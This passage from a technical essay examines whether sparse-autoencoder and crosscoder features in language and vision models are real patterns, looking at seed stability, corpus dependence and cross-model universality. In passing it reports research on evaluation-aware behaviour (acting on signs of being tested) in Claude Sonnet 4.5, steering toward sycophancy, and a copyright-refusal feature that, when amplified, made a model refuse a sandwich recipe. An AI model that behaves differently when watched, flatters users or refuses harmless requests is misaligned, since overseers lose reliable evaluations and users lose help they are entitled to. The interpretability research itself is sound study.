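A more basic problem is that most of these comparisons cover only directions, while a dictionary feature also has a rule for when it is active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared both in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. For TopK dictionaries on Pythia 160M, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but of the matched features active on a token in either run, only 40% were active in both. Each run had 40 active features per token, so about 23 were shared. They also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on some inputs. When they allowed features to have negative strengths,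 the overlap rose from 40% to 63%.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found much better agreement for features that recur. They trained three TopK dictionaries on Pythia 70M and called a feature stable if both other runs contained a similar direction. On new text, the activation strength of a stable feature typically had a correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match and close to zero with that of its second-best match. The two results are probably compatible, because Nelson and colleagues' figure includes features without a good match and counts weakly active features as much as strongly active ones, even though a slight change can push a weakly active feature out of the top $k$.

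Lim and colleagues also showed that researchers can use six simple statistics about each feature, all from a single run, to tell stable features from unstable ones with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to recur more often because every run should be forced to find them. Researchers can therefore pick out features that are likely to recur with less compute. This doesn't show whether the unstable features are accidents, and similar activity on text doesn't prove that two features have the same effect on the network.

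Consistency across runs is a sensible goal, but only together with other tests. Using the same seed for every run could make them agree perfectly, but that agreement would not be evidence that the features are real. A well-intentioned change of training method can have a milder version of the same effect. In the example of the coloured shapes, the L1 penalty could lead every run to the same nine wrong features. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a better approach. They pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the activations about as well.

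### A feature that only one training corpus brings out

The text used to train the autoencoder also affects which features it finds. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with web text and the other with conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and the researchers put both kinds of text into the model's chat format.

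They then looked for the model's *refusal direction*, the difference between its average activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. Other researchers had found this direction without a sparse autoencoder. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. The most important chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the web dictionary was broader and was often active on words like "bomb" and "terrorists".

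Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are so rare in web text that an autoencoder with limited capacity doesn't learn a separate feature for them. In support of this, a dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat data captured the refusal direction better than the web-text dictionary did. The choice of text mattered more than the choice between the base model and the chat model.

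In this first kind of case, I expect the feature to be real, and its absence from the web dictionary is only weak evidence against it. Both dictionaries describe the same network, and the refusal direction was present in its activations whichever text was used to train the autoencoder. A different method had already found that direction, and interventions confirmed that it affects refusals, which is triangulation in Ladyman's sense.

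Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary on each corpus, so some of the differences between the dictionaries may come from the random seeds. They also interpreted the chat feature using chat data, so its label still needs testing on other text. If the label holds there, the feature passes the first condition outside the corpus that produced it. It need not count as a separate discovery from the refusal direction, since the two may be the same pattern.

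The choice of corpus can also affect how well features agree across seeds. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and colleagues argued in 2025 that outside text can be partly unlike the model's training data, and reported that dictionaries trained on the model's own output agreed better across seeds. If so, some features may be unstable because the text was poorly chosen.

### A meaning that changes with the corpus

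A different problem is that the same direction can seem to mean different things in different collections of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before sparse autoencoders came into use on language models. They studied single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, by reading the ten sentences that activated each neuron most in each of four collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of pockets and bags.

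On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to the fact that each dataset occupies its own part of BERT's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within each part. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. They call a concept *global* if a direction tracks it everywhere, and *dataset-level* if the direction tracks it only in the region where one dataset lies.

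A label from one of these collections fails the first condition as a claim about BERT in general, because "questions about songs" wrongly predicts neuron 221's top sentences on Wikipedia. The label might still work on new questions from Quora. But random directions also produce lists of sentences with a shared topic there, so the cluster of similar sentences may be the better description. Someone who knows which sentences lie close together can predict that they share a topic without mentioning the neuron. If the neuron adds nothing to that prediction, it is redundant even within Quora.

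Dictionary features are less exposed to this problem than neurons, because most are inactive on nearly all text, whereas some sentences will always rank highest along any direction. But a label based on a single corpus can still mislead. Before concluding that a feature's meaning has changed, a researcher should look for a broader label that covers every corpus. The feature that seemed to be about buffers also responded to "buff" and Buffy. Such a feature has one meaning, though each corpus shows only part of it, and it can pass the test under the broader label. If the only label that fits is a list of unrelated topics, one for each corpus, the feature fails as a single pattern, although some items on the list may be real patterns in their own domains.

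### A feature that works in only one domain

A feature may also have a clear meaning in one kind of text but be inactive or useless elsewhere, like the "living room" feature that worked in English but not in French. This limit doesn't count against a feature if someone can state the domain in advance and the feature supports correct predictions within it.

This is harder for abstract features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether features from Gemma 2 models track answerability, a model's ability to recognise which questions it can answer, across a range of datasets. The features transferred inconsistently between domains, and within a domain they did worse than probes trained directly on the activations. An answerability feature might still be real for one kind of question. Its defender would have to say which kind and show that the feature works on new questions of that kind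 and adds something beyond the probe. If nobody can predict which datasets the feature will work on without trying them, the label "answerability" is too broad, and the feature has not yet passed the first condition under a narrower label.

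## Features found in only one model

Two dictionaries for the same network describe the same activations, so a feature missing from one of them may still be in the network. When researchers compare dictionaries for different networks, a feature can be missing from one because that network doesn't have it. Bricken and colleagues regard universality, or whether the same features form in different models, as one of the biggest questions about features, partly because if they do, lessons from one model might apply to others.

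### Does a real pattern have to turn up elsewhere?

The argument against features found in only one model is that they may be accidents of training. A network's starting weights and the order of its training text are arbitrary, and they might leave it with a direction that tracks nothing of interest. Separately trained networks differ in these respects, so if they all learn the same feature, the cause is probably something they share. Ladyman's idea of triangulation supports this argument, since a real object should be detectable in more than one way. On this argument, a feature found in only one model resembles an experimental result that only one laboratory can obtain.

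A feature found in only one model can still meet Ladyman and Ross's first condition, which requires correct inferences about unobserved cases but doesn't require those cases to come from another model. Looking for the feature in a second model differs from repeating an experiment in a second laboratory, because the laboratories study the same thing and the two models are different things. The feature is more like a species of bird that lives on a single island. Biologists who have studied some of the birds can predict what the next one will eat and what will happen to the population if rats arrive. A language model offers far more new cases than an island does, because researchers can give it any text they like, change any activation and repeat the run exactly.

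Ladyman's later work fits this reading. He holds that scientists identify an object in a local environment in which it behaves in stable ways. Biology applies only where there is life, and chemistry only where nuclei can hold electrons. Physicists study particular objects too, and cosmologists model the history of one universe. The test's second condition doesn't require several systems either, since a single network's activations can supply the data. An accidental origin doesn't count against a feature, just as it doesn't count against an island species that exists because a storm blew a few birds off course.

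A feature found in only one model can pass the test, although this applies Ladyman and Ross's conditions to neural networks, which they don't discuss. Someone who knows such a feature only through one dictionary has some reason to suspect that it is an artifact of the method, and a match in another model would have reduced that suspicion. Biologists have much less reason to suspect this of a bird, because they can catch it and compare its DNA with that of related species. A one-model feature also can't support general claims such as "language models have a feature for Arabic script", and its label is of no use to people who study other models.

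### How to compare features across models

Researchers can compare directions when two dictionaries describe the same network, but not when they describe different networks, because the seventeenth activation in one model does not correspond to the seventeenth in another, and the models may have different numbers of activations.

The simplest alternative is to run both models on the same text and correlate how strongly their features activate. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 for two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. This comparison slightly favours the features, since each had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because either the models or their dictionaries may have differed.

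Features that are active on the same text may have different effects. The two Arabic units had very similar activity, but their effects on the vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair, active on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, had a correlation of 0.98 in activity but a negative correlation in effects. Both features make the full stop after the abbreviation more likely, and they differ mainly in their effects on tokens that were already implausible. To discount such tokens, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's strength on each token by its effect on the token that actually came next. On this measure, features that were active together usually helped to predict the same tokens.

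A different method compares whole feature spaces. If the directions for "cat" and "dog" are close together in one model, the matching directions should be close together in the other. When feature $i$ in one model has partner $\pi(i)$ in the other, one can therefore check whether

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)},\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(j)})$$

rise and fall together over many pairs of features. Lan and colleagues compared language models along these lines in 2024 and reported clear similarities. But two spaces can be similar overall even if a particular feature in one has no counterpart in the other. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, add that matching features after training finds partners for only a minority of them.

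Researchers can avoid matching by training one dictionary on several models at once. In a *crosscoder*, each feature has a single strength $f_j$ but a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{A}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}^{A}_j+\mathbf{b}^{A},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{B}=\sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}^{B}_j+\mathbf{b}^{B}$$

If feature $j$'s direction for model B is close to zero in length, the feature contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of B's activations, and researchers call it exclusive to A. A slightly different method, the *universal sparse autoencoder*, encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model at each training step and uses the resulting feature strengths to reconstruct the activations of all the models.

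*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that dictionaries shared across models align only the features' index numbers, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. The objection is fair, and whether feature 500 is the same pattern in two models still has to be tested.

### How much models share

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a joint dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision models. DinoV2 had been trained on images alone, SigLIP on images paired with text, and ViT on labelled images. For each feature, the researchers measured how evenly its activity was spread over the models, on a scale from 0 (one model only) to 1 (all three equally). More than 1,000 features scored close to 1. Another cluster scored around 0.6, about the score of a feature that is equally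 active in two models and never active in the third ($\ln 2/\ln 3\approx 0.63$). Few features belonged mainly to one model.

A feature that the models use equally often can still be active on different images in each. When a feature was active in DinoV2, it was active in all three models only 27% of the time on average. For the other two models, the figures were 33% and 34%. The joint dictionary also differed a lot from dictionaries trained on each model separately. Between 23% and 38% of its features had a counterpart in those dictionaries with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with none for random vectors.

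A few features were active only in DinoV2. Some responded to lines running towards a vanishing point, and others to scenes tilted to the left or right. Thasarathan and colleagues point out that DinoV2 is trained to treat different views of an image consistently, which would explain why it tracks perspective. This kind of explanation strengthens the case that a feature found in one model is a real pattern, because it accounts for the feature's absence elsewhere. However, the dictionary covered only each model's final layer, so the other models may represent perspective in earlier layers.

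Ognev and colleagues studied language models from four families (Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma), with one to two billion parameters each. A joint dictionary of 32,768 features explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained on one model each. On a typical token, each model by itself selected 128 features, 59 of which were shared by all four. Those 59 alone explained 72.5% of the variance, so the features not shared by all four added relatively little.

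Ognev and colleagues also listed the 50 places in a text where each feature was most active. Between two models, the lists for a typical feature shared 37 places, compared with 15 for the best matches between separately trained dictionaries and almost none by chance. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar agreement for a joint dictionary covering Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. Among 590 candidate features, the median overlap between the models' top inputs (shared inputs divided by all inputs on either list) was 0.569, which would be about 36 shared inputs for two lists of 50.

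Separate dictionaries probably understate how much models have in common, since even two runs on the same model divide its activations differently. But joint training itself creates some agreement. Ognev and colleagues' loss includes a term that rewards using one model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing this term reduced the overlap from 20 places to 10 and the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. In a fairer test, they froze the dictionary and attached a new model, which received its own encoder and directions but had to use the existing list of features. For Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from that of the original four models, the frozen dictionary explained 97% as much variance as the model's own separate dictionary.

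The models are less alike in what their features do than in what activates them. Ognev and colleagues scored how well labels described the text that activates each feature, and these scores correlated at about 0.9 between models. Scores for how well the labels described a feature's effects correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. A feature can therefore be a shared pattern in the models' activations without being one in their behaviour.

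### Features that only seem to belong to one model

A small sample can make a shared feature look as if only one model uses it. Ognev and colleagues counted a model as using a feature if it selected that feature on at least 0.1% of tokens. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, the cut-off is 20 times, so a feature that one model selected 21 times and the other three selected 19 times each would count as used by only one model. When the researchers extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the apparent one-model features were still found in just one model. Another 36% were shared, and 42% fell below the cut-off in all four models. By contrast, 92% of the features that all four models shared in the small sample were still shared in the large one.

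A crosscoder can make a more systematic error. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders that compare a base model with a chat model made from it by *fine-tuning*, meaning further training on narrower data. Earlier researchers had found features with no direction in the base model and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them. Minder and colleagues traced many of these to the L1 penalty, which in a crosscoder is

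$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}_j\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}_j\rVert\big)$$

One cause of error is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept always has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If the concept's true strength in a model is $s$ and the feature contributes $y$, the squared error plus the penalty is $(s-y)^2+\lambda y$. This is smallest at $y=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.3$, the feature contributes 0.85 to the chat model and nothing to the base model. It then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the concept is present in both.

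The other error, *latent decoupling*, can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models:

1. Both models represent a concept with strength 1 along a direction of length one.
2. A single shared feature reconstructs it in both models and incurs a penalty of $1\times(1+1)=2$, times $\lambda$.
3. The crosscoder could instead use two features that are always active together, one with no direction in the base model and one with no direction in the chat model. The penalty is $1\times(0+1)+1\times(1+0)=2$, times $\lambda$ again.
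4. The reconstruction is the same too, so training has no reason to prefer the shared feature. If the models also use the concept in partly different contexts, an accurate description needs three features (one shared and one for each model), while the misleading one still needs only two. A dictionary with limited room then benefits from the misleading description.
5. Someone who looks only at the lengths of the directions concludes that fine-tuning introduced a new concept.

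To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take the feature's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\lVert\beta f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}_j-\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

To test whether a feature is specific to the chat model, researchers find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but 2,132 of them had a ratio above 0.6. In a comparison of two reasoning models, 58 of 59 apparently new features were not exclusive to one model by this measure.

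A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, removed most of the errors. It keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text, so using two features where one would do leaves less room for others. On Gemma, it identified 134 features as exclusive to the chat model, and only one was misclassified. Fine-tuning therefore produces features that the base model lacks. Some of the ones in Gemma respond to false statements by the user, and others to questions about the model's own feelings.

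In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. The two models seem to represent the same concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. If a dictionary feature is a direction together with an activation rule, the models share the direction and only the rule is specific to one model.

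Crosscoders can also miss real one-model features, because a shared feature reduces the error for two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered more of the exclusive ones but usually also produced more false positives. A reserved feature has no direction in the other model by design, so its absence there doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. To check exclusivity independently, they learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translate the feature's direction, steer both models and have a judge model compare the results. Most of the features they identified as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

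### Agreement that comes from shared text

Agreement between models can also be weak evidence of what they have learned. Bricken and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture and training text, and acknowledge that agreement between such models is the weakest form of universality. If both models learned a feature because it helped them predict that text, the feature is real in both, but models trained on other text might not have it.

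A more serious worry is that dictionaries may agree only because the networks pass on regularities in their input. Dictionaries find readable features even in random networks, so two untrained networks given the same text could both have a feature for "trainers", and their dictionaries would agree although neither network had learned anything. Using models with different training data doesn't remove this problem, because researchers still compare the features by running both models on the same text.

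Fewer than 2% of Ognev and colleagues' features detect a single token, and for the median feature the most common token makes up only 12% of its strongest examples. Features for phrases or topics could still come from the text. Training a joint dictionary on untrained versions of the same four models would help test this. If typical features still shared 30 of their 50 strongest examples, the 37 shared in the trained models would be little evidence of learning, but if they shared only five, most of the agreement would have to come from learning.

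Whether agreement between two networks is good evidence of learning also depends on the feature. Both will probably distinguish Arabic script from other text even if neither has learned anything, so agreement on that feature is weak evidence. But a random network is very unlikely to have a feature for false statements by the user. If two trained models both have one, and it has the same effect in both, passing on the input is a poor explanation for the agreement.

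### Triangulation within one model

When only one model has a feature, agreement between several methods applied to that model can partly replace agreement between models. A probe learns a direction from labelled examples without favouring sparse descriptions, while a dictionary is trained to give sparse descriptions without using labels. An intervention tests whether the network uses the direction they find. If all three methods support the same direction, as they did for the refusal direction in the Qwen chat model, a bias in the dictionary's training is unlikely to explain the feature.

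Checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, can show when a feature appears. If a feature causes a behaviour, it shouldn't appear later than the behaviour. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic compared models in this way to track how evaluation-aware behaviour (roughly, acting on signs of being tested) emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each checkpoint inherits its weights from the one before, so checkpoints are not independent systems. But they differ in fewer ways than separate models do, which makes it easier to connect a new feature with a new behaviour.

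Another method may also find a direction that matches no single dictionary feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a method without a dictionary to find directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour in Llama. None of their crosscoder's 131,072 features had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of these directions. Yet steering Qwen with a combination of the nearest shared features made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The dictionary had spread the pattern over several features, so the evidence supports the direction rather than any single feature.

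Researchers should also choose the candidate before running the other tests. Suppose an accidental feature has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent tests. Someone who searches a dictionary of 32,768 features for any that pass all three will find about 33 by luck. If one method picks a single candidate in advance, an accidental feature has a 1% chance of passing the other two tests.

### A quirk trained into one model

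Jiralerspong and Bricken provide examples of features tied to one model's behavior. In GPT-OSS-20B, they unexpectedly found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce protected text, though it mostly invented the content. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In Qwen3-8B, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three training runs of the crosscoder. Steering it changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that only the representation is exclusive to Qwen, since Llama may contain information about the party's positions without having a matching direction. They make no claim about whether deliberate training or an accident of the data produced these features.

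Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on several thousand conversations in which the assistant brings up lighthouses whenever somebody asks about money. A BatchTopK crosscoder then compares the fine-tuned model with its earlier version and finds a feature that is active at the end of questions about money and has no direction in the earlier version. In this invented case, we can know that the feature came from the fine-tuning.

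Its absence from other companies' models is no evidence against it. What matters is how likely that absence would be in each case:

$$\frac{P(\text{absent elsewhere}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{absent elsewhere}\mid\text{accident})}\approx\frac{1}{1}$$

The other models were not trained on those conversations, so we would expect them to lack the feature whether or not it is real. Failing to find a feature for Arabic script in a model that writes good Arabic would be more informative, because we would expect such a model to have one.

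The researchers should first apply Minder and colleagues' test. If the ratio is close to 1, the earlier version also had the feature, which probably just represents questions about money. Fine-tuning may then have changed only how later layers use it. In that case, the link between money and lighthouses would be a real pattern in the fine-tuned model's behaviour, but this layer would have no feature found only in that model.

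If the ratio is close to 0, the researchers can write down predictions about the feature and test them on new conversations. The feature should be active when people ask about mortgages in unfamiliar wording, and perhaps inactive when they ask about the history of coins. Switching it off should remove the mentions of lighthouses but leave the financial advice intact, and switching it on during a question about soup should make them appear. An equally large change in a random direction should have neither effect. In checkpoints from the fine-tuning, the feature and the habit should grow together. A feature that passes these tests meets Ladyman and Ross's first condition without evidence from a second model.

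For the second condition, the feature's strongest rival description is probably the average difference between the two versions' activations on questions about money, which anyone can compute without a dictionary. If this direction predicts everything the feature predicts, the feature is redundant as a description. But two methods would then have found the same pattern, which makes the pattern more likely to be real.

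The company could also repeat the fine-tuning with a different seed. If the same feature appeared again, the conversations would probably be the cause. If the habit appeared again but depended on a different feature, the original feature would still be real in the original model, just as a bird species on one island is still real if an unrelated species on the next island eats the same fruit.
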